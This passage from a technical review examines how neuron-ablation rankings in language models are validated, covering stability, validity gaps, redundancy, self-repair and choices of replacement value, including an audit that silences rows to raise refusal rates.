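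Silencing by one ranking can even give better perplexity but worse accuracy than silencing by another. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, used different rankings to choose which attention heads to silence in four small models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one ranking led to lower loss on the model's reasoning text than another, but its accuracy on mathematics problems was 20.5 points lower. That difference comes from only three runs and could be due to chance.

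Other evidence suggests that activation size alone is a poor guide to a neuron's importance. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight scores for finding groups of neurons that explain a model's predictions. The best score combines a neuron's activation with the gradient.

### What a stable ranking shows

Ranking rows by mean activation gave nearly the same order from 8 passages as from 128, with a correlation of 0.994. Eight passages are therefore enough to estimate each row's average output, but this agreement doesn't show that average output measures importance. Magnitude gives a correlation of exactly 1 because it uses no text, and ranking the rows by their position in the file would do the same.

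Stability isn't evidence against a ranking either. The claim in the paper's introduction that the most stable ranking is the least faithful overstates the results. Wanda was the most stable of the rankings that use text, but removing the rows ranked lowest by magnitude did more damage on this model than removing those ranked lowest by Wanda. Among the three attribution rankings (LRP, IG and consensus), IG was more stable and safer than LRP.

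A ranking can also remain useful when some of the rows it selects change. About 22 percent of the rows in LRP's lowest 30 percent changed when the researchers used 128 passages instead of 8, yet perplexity after removal only fell from 1,092 to 830. Many rows near the cut-off are presumably about equally unimportant, so it matters little which of them are removed.

Low stability is a more serious problem when researchers want to interpret a single neuron's rank. Mishra measured the damage from silencing feed-forward neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two halves of the data. The rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30, and 0.781 for groups of 100. The typical effect of one neuron was a quarter of the smallest effect the calculation could reliably detect, so the ranking of individual neurons was mostly noise.

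Stability and causal importance therefore need separate tests. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) runs both on circuits, the sets of connected components thought to perform a task. It measures how much a circuit changes when the data are resampled and how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

### The validity gap

Eswar and colleagues summarise the two removal orders in one number, the validity gap:

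gap = perplexity with the most important rows removed − perplexity with the least important rows removed

A good ranking should have a large positive gap, but mean activation has one too (790,875 on LLaMA-3.1-8B), because removing its top rows gives a perplexity of 930,749. The consensus ranking's gap is only about twice as large, although its lowest rows are far safer to remove. When removing the top rows raises perplexity towards a million, a difference of 140,000 from removing the lowest rows hardly affects the gap.

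Dividing the two perplexities instead of subtracting them gives both ends of the ranking equal weight. This is equivalent to subtracting the average losses, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. The table compares the two calculations on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with gaps in millions.

| Ranking | LLaMA gap | LLaMA ratio | Qwen gap | Qwen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.12 | 0.8 | −5.1 | 0.3 |
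| Magnitude | 0.98 | 1.9 | 1,650 | 225 |
| Wanda | 0.62 | 2.7 | −9.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean activation | 0.79 | 6.7 | 311 | 4,700 |
| LRP | 8.32 | 10,000 | 37.4 | 52,000 |
| IG | 1.40 | 14,300 | 26.8 | 117,000 |
| Consensus | 1.54 | 23,300 | 28.3 | 151,000 |

On Qwen3-8B, magnitude comes first by gap and mean activation second, ahead of all three attribution rankings. Yet removing the rows that magnitude ranks lowest gives a perplexity of 7.4 million, compared with 187 for the consensus ranking. By ratio, the attribution rankings come first on both models. But mean activation's ratio of 4,700 on Qwen still looks good even though the model fails without the rows it ranks lowest, so it is best to report both perplexities.

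Mean activation seems to identify the most important neurons correctly but not the least important ones. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, silencing the top 5 percent of neurons by mean activation raised perplexity to 715,000, compared with 611,000 for LRP and 653,000 for IG. Haider and colleagues also did the most damage by silencing the neurons with the largest activations. In an experiment that silences only top-ranked neurons, mean activation would look as good as IG.

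### Does subtraction cancel the shock of removal?

Silencing many neurons puts a model in a state it never encountered in training. The resulting damage may come from that unfamiliar state rather than from losing what the neurons contributed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes the same problem with removing pixels from images: the output may change simply because the network never saw such images in training.

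*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). Researchers remove the pixels that a method ranks highest, retrain the network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because the retrained network has learned from such images, a drop in accuracy means the removed pixels held information it couldn't get from the remaining pixels. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

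But *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR's retraining produces a series of new networks, so the test reveals more about the data than about the original network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that the test favours methods that produce blurry maps of importance. For neurons, retraining would measure the lasting damage discussed earlier.

Eswar and colleagues do not retrain the model. They argue that both removal orders silence the same number of rows, so the shock is the same in both and cancels when they subtract one result from the other. As evidence, they report that the random ranking has a gap near zero or below it.

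Silencing equal numbers of rows doesn't guarantee equal disruption, though. Suppose one row outputs 50 on every text, and another outputs 0.1 for singular nouns and −0.1 for plural ones. The first carries no information about the text, so a constant could replace it without loss. Setting it to zero still changes every later layer's input far more than silencing the second does. Mean activation ranks the first row higher, so the method's gap would be positive even if the model needed only the second. The random ranking can't reveal this problem, because its top and bottom rows have similar outputs on average.

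This explanation fits mean activation better than the attribution scores, which rank neurons in roughly the opposite order. A direct check would be to silence low-ranked rows similar in size to the top-ranked ones. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) includes a similar control, silencing the neurons with the largest weights instead of those it identifies as critical.

The gaps for random rankings are also far from zero, at −116,854 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and −5.1 million on Qwen3-8B. Since a random ranking has no real top or bottom, these gaps come from chance. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, six random sets of the same size gave perplexities from 231,310 to 707,057. Chance variation this large could account for some of the reported gaps. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, the LRP gap is 125,716 and the random gap is 47,930.

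The low perplexities after removing the least important rows are stronger evidence than the gap, because a shock would raise perplexity. Layer-matched random controls help show where the advantage comes from.

| Rows removed | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest by LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random, in LRP's layer pattern | 459 | 649 |
| Lowest by IG | 97.8 | 229 |
| Random, in IG's layer pattern | 1,301 | 3,239 |

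Removing random rows in LRP's layer pattern did slightly less damage than removing the rows LRP chose. The order might change with another random draw, but the result gives no sign that LRP can identify the unimportant rows within a layer. Its whole advantage over random removal could come from taking more rows from layers where removal does less damage. IG is better at choosing rows within a layer. Removing its chosen rows did about a thirteenth as much damage as removing random ones in the same layer pattern. But most of IG's advantage comes from the layer pattern, which alone lowered perplexity from 762,286 to 1,301.

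Eswar and colleagues instead compare these controls with the consensus ranking's 66.1 and conclude that the choice of layers can't explain that ranking's success. Their conclusion is fair, but they don't address the result for LRP.

The audit also reports that rows where LRP and IG disagree carry a stronger signal than the consensus. Silencing the rows in LRP's lowest 30 percent but not in IG's gave a perplexity of 28.0, compared with 66.1 for the consensus. But the two lists share about two thirds of their rows, so the disputed set would contain only about 10 percent of the model's rows unless the researchers enlarged it. Silencing the lowest 10 percent of the consensus ranking gave a perplexity of 16.2, so the comparison doesn't support the claim if the sets differed in size.

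### Rows whose removal makes a model refuse

In the second half of the audit, Eswar and colleagues ranked rows for one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They used matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in five areas: hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law. For each prompt, they compared the model's scores for opening words such as "Unfortunately" with those for words such as "Sure". They then used LRP and IG to measure how much each row pushed the model towards complying.

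The ranking uses three percentile ranks, each between 0 and 1 within the row's layer:

score = push to comply on harmful prompts − push to comply on harmless prompts − λ × importance for ordinary text

With λ at 0.5, a row with ranks of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.40 scores 0.45. If its rank on harmless prompts were 0.90 instead of 0.30, its score would fall to −0.15, because the row would support compliance in general. Silencing the top rows should therefore make the model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

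The table shows LRP results for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The unedited model scored 51 percent on GSM8K.

| Area | Rows silenced | Harmful prompts refused | Refused with layer-matched random rows | Harmless prompts not refused | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2 | 81.4 | 27.4 | 99.6 | 29.2 |
| Crime | 2 | 92.6 | 26.4 | 99.2 | 18.8 |
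| Adult | 1 | 49.8 | 4.3 | 99.2 | 22.7 |
| Medicine | 10 | 76.8 | 0.3 | 97.2 | 0 |
| Law | 10 | 56.0 | 0.5 | 95.8 | 0 |

The unedited model refused 48.8 percent of the hate prompts and 2.4 percent of the legal prompts. Silencing the chosen rows raised both rates considerably, and perplexity barely changed for hate and crime. A broken model would not have started refusing harmful prompts while still answering harmless ones, so breakdown is an unlikely explanation for these two areas. The edited models also refused most of the harmful prompts about hate and crime in SorryBench, a separate collection.

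Mean activation failed this test as well. Silencing its top rows lowered the share of hate prompts refused to 12.4 percent.

The share of harmless prompts answered partly reflects how the researchers chose their settings. They tried 36 combinations of λ and the number of rows, and kept the one with the most refusals among those that refused at most 10 percent of harmless prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts look harmful but are not, refusals rose from about 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent after edits based on the attribution rankings. The edits also removed much of the model's ability in mathematics.

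The layer-matched random rows show that choosing the right layers isn't enough, but comparing against them overstates the effect. For hate, editing random rows lowered refusals from 48.8 to 27.4 percent, so the refusal rate with the chosen rows was 54 points above the control but only 33 points above the unedited model.

For medicine and law, the control probably broke the model. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* reports that accuracy on four benchmarks fell to zero when the share of randomly silenced neurons in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct approached 10 percent. A model too damaged to write a sentence can't write a refusal, so the control's 0.3 and 0.5 percent are weak evidence about which rows matter for refusal. The chosen rows had an advantage in all five areas because the λ term favored rows that ordinary text doesn't need. A fairer control would silence random rows that matter as little for ordinary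 text as the chosen ones.

The better attribution method also varied by model. IG produced more refusals than LRP in nine of ten cases on the two smaller Llama models, but the methods were about even on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and on Qwen3-8B.

### Sufficient, specific and necessary

Silencing rows selected with either LRP or IG made the models refuse, but the two methods selected largely different rows. The overlap between their top 1 percent of rows was 3 to 6 percent, measured as shared rows divided by all rows on either list. About 6 to 11 of every 100 rows on each list were therefore also on the other, compared with an expected one in 100 for two random lists.

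Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that their sets are sufficient and specific, but not that they are necessary. A set is sufficient, in their sense, if silencing it produces the effect, and specific if silencing random rows in the same layers doesn't. It would be necessary if the effect occurred only when those particular rows were silenced, and the small overlap between two effective sets is good evidence against that.

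"Necessary" and "sufficient" often describe the working neurons instead of their removal. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use the usual definitions, in which a circuit is necessary if removing it hurts performance and sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour alone. Suppose a lamp has two switches in series, so both must be closed for it to light. Opening switch A is sufficient for darkness but not necessary, because opening B also works. Closing A, however, is necessary for light. A set that is sufficient in the audit's sense can therefore be necessary in the usual sense.

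The lamp is also a reason to doubt the paper's conclusion that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace". If other rows could replace the silenced ones, the model would have kept complying. It refused after losing either set, so compliance seems to depend on both. Perhaps many rows each add a little to the score for complying, and silencing enough of them, in any combination, makes the model refuse. There would then be many ways to cause refusal, but that wouldn't mean the model has spare neurons.

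Different sets also do not imply different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits that produce equivalent outputs even though their overlap is as low as 0.37, and recommends testing each circuit under the conditions used to find the others.

Li and Subramani ran a test of this kind across six tasks, comparing the loss on a task from silencing its own circuit with the average loss from silencing the other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the difference was only 0.7 points with one attribution method and 5.4 with another. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks. But the neurons selected in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of those selected for any one example.

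Even a direct silencing test can favour the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits for the same task and finds that the circuit that scores better under silencing sometimes performs worse on new data. In one group of such pairs, choosing by that score lowered performance on new data by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

Unlike Li and Subramani's experiment, the refusal experiment does not compare results across areas. In Qwen3-8B, the top LRP rows for hate and crime overlapped by 0.445, while neither set overlapped with the rows for medicine or law by more than 0.13. Silencing the rows for hate and counting refusals of prompts about law would show whether the edit is specific to hate or makes the model refuse more in general.

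## Redundancy, compensation and the choice of replacement value

Two researchers can silence neurons from the same ranking of the same model and measure very different losses. If one silences 100 neurons and the other 250, the extra 150 may include the last neurons carrying some information. One may let later layers adjust to the silencing while the other holds them fixed, or one may set the neurons to zero and the other to their means. Any of these choices can determine whether the top-ranked neurons look important.

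### Scoring neurons by information

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, silenced neurons one after another in ranked order, without restoring any. Their small networks classified handwritten digits, pictures of clothing or CIFAR-10 photographs, and they averaged each result over 35 or 50 separately trained copies.

They treated each neuron as either on or off for a given image. For each class c, they measured how far the neuron's behaviour on that class departs from its behaviour on all images:

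d(c) = sum over on and off of P(state given c) × log2[P(state given c) / P(state)]

The average of d(c) over all images is the mutual information, which scores a neuron for all classes together. The largest d(c) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity, which scores the neuron for the class it distinguishes best. The table gives both scores, in bits, for two neurons in a network with ten equally common classes.

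| Neuron | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| On for one class only | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| On for five of the ten classes | 1 | 1 |

The first neuron ranks highest by KL selectivity and the second by mutual information. Similarly, ranking neurons by their maximum class drop can produce a different top neuron than ranking them by their mean class drop.

KL selectivity doesn't rank neurons for a chosen class, because it scores each neuron only on its own best class. Amjad and colleagues point out that if one class is especially easy to recognise, every neuron in a layer might score highest for that class, and the ranking would then ignore the other classes. Sorting neurons by d(c) would rank them for a chosen class c.

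### Cumulative and single-neuron results

Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons in a digit-classification network together by mutual information. Silencing the lowest-ranked neurons did more harm than silencing random ones, and far more in networks trained with dropout. Most of the low-ranked neurons were in the first layer, where they detect simple features that later neurons need. Like the single-unit results of Morcos and colleagues, this suggests that informative neurons are not the important ones.

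Within each layer, silencing the neurons with the highest scores generally did the most damage, at least in networks with the common ReLU activation function, which turns negative values into zero. But the two scores did not always agree. In the second layer of the clothing networks, silencing neurons with low KL selectivity did more harm than silencing random ones, while neurons with low mutual information were fairly safe to silence. Like the class selectivity index, KL selectivity can be low for a useful neuron that responds to several classes.

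Morcos and colleagues silenced units one at a time and found no positive relationship within layers between a unit's score and the damage. Amjad and colleagues argue that single removals often reveal little because other neurons carry the same information. This is plausible, but they did not test it by silencing single neurons in their own networks. Batch normalisation may also explain the difference in results. Morcos and colleagues mostly used it, and when Amjad and colleagues did, they also found no clear link between a neuron's score and the damage.

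### The shape of a removal curve

The fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks has 500 neurons. Amjad and colleagues had to silence about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons before the network could no longer classify, although 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. A removal curve for such a layer stays fairly flat while spare neurons remain and steepens once they run out.

The conclusion therefore depends on k. Silencing the top 100 neurons would probably reduce performance only slightly, and a researcher might decide that the ranking was poor, while silencing the top 250 would show that the network could not work without them. A k that is too small for one layer can also be more than enough for another. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active, so silencing the top 70 was enough to destroy performance.

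Published experiments use very different values of k. Zhao and colleagues silenced 1 percent of neurons in their study of cultures, while Haider and colleagues silenced 30 percent of a layer. If an experiment tests only one k and finds a small loss, the silenced set could be either unimportant or redundant.

Redundancy can also affect global and class-specific sets differently. Suppose a layer has eight interchangeable neurons for each of ten classes, and the network recognises a class as long as three of its eight neurons work. If we silence the top k neurons in the ranking for one class, the network fails on that class at k = 6. If we instead use a global ranking that takes one neuron from each class in turn, the network doesn't fail on any class until k = 51, when one class loses its sixth neuron. A test at k = 10 would therefore make only the class-specific set look important, even though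 the network would fail on every class without the 80 neurons at the top of the global ranking.

Within one layer, then, redundancy probably hides more of the importance of a global set than of a class-specific set. The reverse could be true in a ranking of the whole network. Amjad and colleagues found that later layers were more redundant. Class-specific neurons are more common in those layers, whereas the top global filters of Inception-v3 were mostly in early layers. Amjad and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of set directly, so both predictions need testing.

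To expose redundancy, researchers could measure the full removal curve instead of the loss at a single k. They could also silence all but the top k neurons and measure the network's performance, as Bau and colleagues did for scenes. If the network works without a set of neurons and also works with only that set, then the set and the remaining neurons can substitute for each other.

The opposite problem is synergy, in which neurons are informative only together. Suppose an image belongs to class 1 exactly when one of two neurons is on and the other is off. If each neuron is on for half the images in each class, its mutual information with the class is zero. Yet silencing either neuron makes the classes impossible to tell apart. Ranking neurons individually by mutual information would put both at the bottom, and an experiment that silences neurons from the top down might never reach them.

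### Compensation by later layers

The duplicates in these examples behave the same way before and after silencing. In language models, later components can also change their output when an earlier one is silenced, an effect called self-repair.

Researchers detect compensation by comparing a component's direct and total effects on a token's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability. The direct effect is the amount the component's own output adds to the logit. The total effect is the change in the logit when researchers silence the component and let all later components respond. If no later component responds, the two effects are equal in size.

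In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the total and direct effects of silencing layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. They had expected it to be at least as large, since silencing a layer could also disrupt the layers after it.

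Silencing an attention layer lowered the logit of the model's preferred token by less than the layer had directly added, for two reasons. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Silencing a layer that directly added 10 to the logit would then lower it by only about 3.

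The model was trained without dropout, so training with parts missing can't explain the result. But McGrath and colleagues silenced whole layers, a much larger change than silencing a few neurons.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) silenced single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied widely from token to token, and silencing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction. They therefore reject any general rule such as "70 percent of the direct effect", so the figure from *The Hydra Effect* is unsuitable for correcting other measurements.

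### How the compensation works

One mechanism is normalisation, which may also contribute to the collapses described earlier. Silencing a head often makes the divisor in the final normalisation step smaller, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change in the logit as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S is the divisor before silencing and S′ is the divisor after it. Suppose the original logit is 15 and the head contributed 0.5. If the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. A 2 percent change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

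Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere they describe the 30 percent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They capped extreme values when computing the average, and they say the result shows only that normalisation matters, not exactly how much.

The other mechanism they identify is a small number of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to the logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Silencing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases tested. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for more than 16 percent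 of tokens, so different inputs seem to involve different neurons.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of cancellation explains self-repair in general. They asked four language models to judge whether statements were true or false, and identified the one or two neurons in each that mattered most to the verdict. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving a single neuron the activation it would have had on the opposite statement removed 52.7 percent of the model's preference for the correct verdict.

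They then varied the neuron's activation in steps. On their scale, λ is 1 at the original activation, −1 at the activation for the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. They modelled a later unit's contribution to the correct verdict as

contribution = own contribution + γ × λ

where γ is the strength of the unit's response to the first neuron. With an own contribution of 0 and γ = −2, the unit contributes −2 in the unaltered model and 0 when λ is 0. Silencing the first neuron seems to activate a backup worth 2 points, but it has only ended an opposition that was there all along. Of 81 later units tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the first neuron.

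Lines fitted at three activation levels also predicted the contributions at levels in between fairly well. This is good evidence against a backup that switches on suddenly at a threshold. It is weaker evidence for one universal mechanism, since most smooth responses look nearly straight over a short range, as Ahmad and colleagues partly acknowledge. They also chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion that opposes the first neuron may not be typical. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the units they checked, but this can't be compared with the 30 percent estimate, which measures something else.

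Later layers also oppose earlier ones when nothing has been silenced. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. This supports the idea of a standing opposition. But they did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where researchers first observed backup heads, so standing opposition can't be the whole explanation.

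Compensation can also change the slope of a removal curve. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M were silenced one after another, the backup response grew and the heads that normally suppress the answer became less active. By the tenth removal, there was almost no suppression left to reduce. Compensation would therefore have offset less of the effect of any further removals, which could make the curve steeper even without duplicate neurons.

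### Measuring the damage without compensation

Compensation can hide much of a component's importance, most clearly in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Three attention heads help supply the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that silencing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Silencing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

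A backup that does nothing in the intact model can look irrelevant. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of silencing each remaining head before and after removing the three main heads, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the three main heads and not to damage in general.

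The same procedure could test a ranking of neurons by silencing the top k and measuring whether the next neurons matter more than before. A simpler check is to repeat the silencing while holding every later component, including the normalisation step, at its original output. If the loss is much larger this way, later components were compensating for the silenced neurons. Researchers need the results both with and without later components held fixed, because holding them fixed also blocks the useful effects that an early neuron has through them.

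Compensation probably biases class-specific rankings more than global ones. Class-specific neurons tend to be in later layers and to favour particular answers, and self-repair restores that kind of contribution. In *The Hydra Effect*, silencing early layers had large total effects even though their direct effects were close to zero. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that some heads with basic, general roles don't seem to be repaired. However, none of these experiments compared globally ranked neurons with class-specific ones, and most silenced heads or layers rather than individual neurons.

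### Four replacement values

Researchers have used or proposed four values to replace a silenced neuron's activation:

- **Zero** sets the activation to 0.
- **Mean** uses the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs.
- **Resampled** uses its activation on another input, picked at random.
- **Optimal** uses the constant that gives the lowest average loss.

Suppose a neuron outputs between 5.0 and 5.2 on every input. A unit in the next layer multiplies this output by 2, adds a bias of −10, and adds contributions from other neurons that range from −3 to 3. The unit outputs zero if the total is negative.

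| Replacement | Activation | 2 × activation − 10 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 to 5.2 | 0 to 0.4 | – |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 10.4 |
| Mean | 5.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Resampled | 5.0 to 5.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 |

Replacing the neuron's activation with zero means the unit's total can never rise above −7, so the unit stays off for every input and the neuron looks vital. If the mean is used instead, almost nothing changes and the neuron looks unimportant. The optimal constant would do at least as well as the mean. All of these results are correct, because the network relies on the neuron for a large constant but gets almost no information about the input from it.

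Amjad and colleagues note that replacing a neuron with any constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the biases in the next layer. In the example, using the mean is the same as deleting the neuron and changing the bias from −10 to 0.2, while using zero leaves the bias at −10. The extreme activations in language models may be a real case of this, since replacing them with their means does little harm.

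Replacing a neuron's output with its mean can do more harm than replacing it with zero. A neuron that outputs 0 and 10 equally often has a mean of 5, which the next layer never normally receives from it. Amjad and colleagues found that zero did less harm than the mean in their digit and clothing networks trained with dropout, especially in the second layer. This makes sense, since dropout trains a network to cope with zeros. Without dropout, the mean sometimes did less harm.

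### Optimal replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can do damage. The replacement deletes the information the component carried, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. They want to measure the effect of the deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

They search for the constant that brings the altered model's predictions closest to the original's, starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. If the replacement varies at random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses.

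They tested the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Small on the same kind of sentence about two people. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1 percent of the loss with zero, 33.0 percent of the loss with the mean and 17.7 percent of the loss with resampling. They interpret this to mean that most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from spoofing, not missing information.

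The replacement value can also change a ranking based on measured damage. Li and Janson compared the rankings from four replacement methods with the ranking from a more careful one, which takes the component's activation from a nearly identical sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero, 0.825 for the mean, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for the optimal constant, so replacing components with zero gave a noticeably different order of importance. This evidence comes from one task and from components much larger than neurons. Finding the optimal constants also takes extra computation for every set of components to be silenced.

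The items used to choose a constant also matter. Suppose a neuron that detects beds has a mean activation of 4 on bedrooms and 0 on the other 364 classes of Places. Its mean over all classes is about 0.01, so replacing it with that mean is almost the same as using zero. Replacing it with its bedroom mean of 4 would leave accuracy on bedrooms nearly unchanged but add false evidence of a bed to every other photograph. The neuron would then seem to matter to every class except the one it detects. An optimal constant chosen only on bedrooms could have the same problem, so researchers should choose replacement values using items from all classes.

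Setting silenced neurons to zero probably biases global rankings more than class-specific ones. It exaggerates the importance of neurons that are strongly active on every input, and these neurons affect many classes. A neuron that is active only for its own class is usually near zero on other inputs anyway. Repeating the experiment with each neuron's mean activation in place of zero would expose the bias. If zero causes a large loss and the mean a small one, the model mainly depends on the neuron's constant level.

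### When zero has too little effect

Setting neurons to zero can also have too little effect. In the fallback test, where models switched to the next most probable language, Gurgurov and colleagues asked 70 questions in English. Setting the language neurons to zero did not cause the switch, so they had to use −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, where values from 0 to −2 had not been enough.

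Setting activations to zero did help when they tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language, but they also activated that language's neurons, which may have made the switch easier. In the fallback test, the model had to switch away from English without that activation. English also had very few neurons specific to it, between 61 and 151 in Llama-3.1-8B depending on the cut-off, while every other language had at least 269.

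Setting a neuron to a negative value does more than silence it. Both models use an activation function called SiLU, whose output never falls below about −0.28. If Gurgurov and colleagues changed the activations directly after this function, as their description suggests, then these neurons never produce −1 or −2.5 on their own. The fallback test would then show that the neurons can push a model away from a language, which is weaker evidence that the model needs them to write in it.

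In this case, setting a class-specific set of neurons to zero may understate what the set can do, while setting it to a large negative value may overstate how much the model depends on it. Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers to that negative value would show how much of the effect comes from the value itself. Testing several values between the neurons' means and −2.5 would show whether the language starts to change within their normal range.
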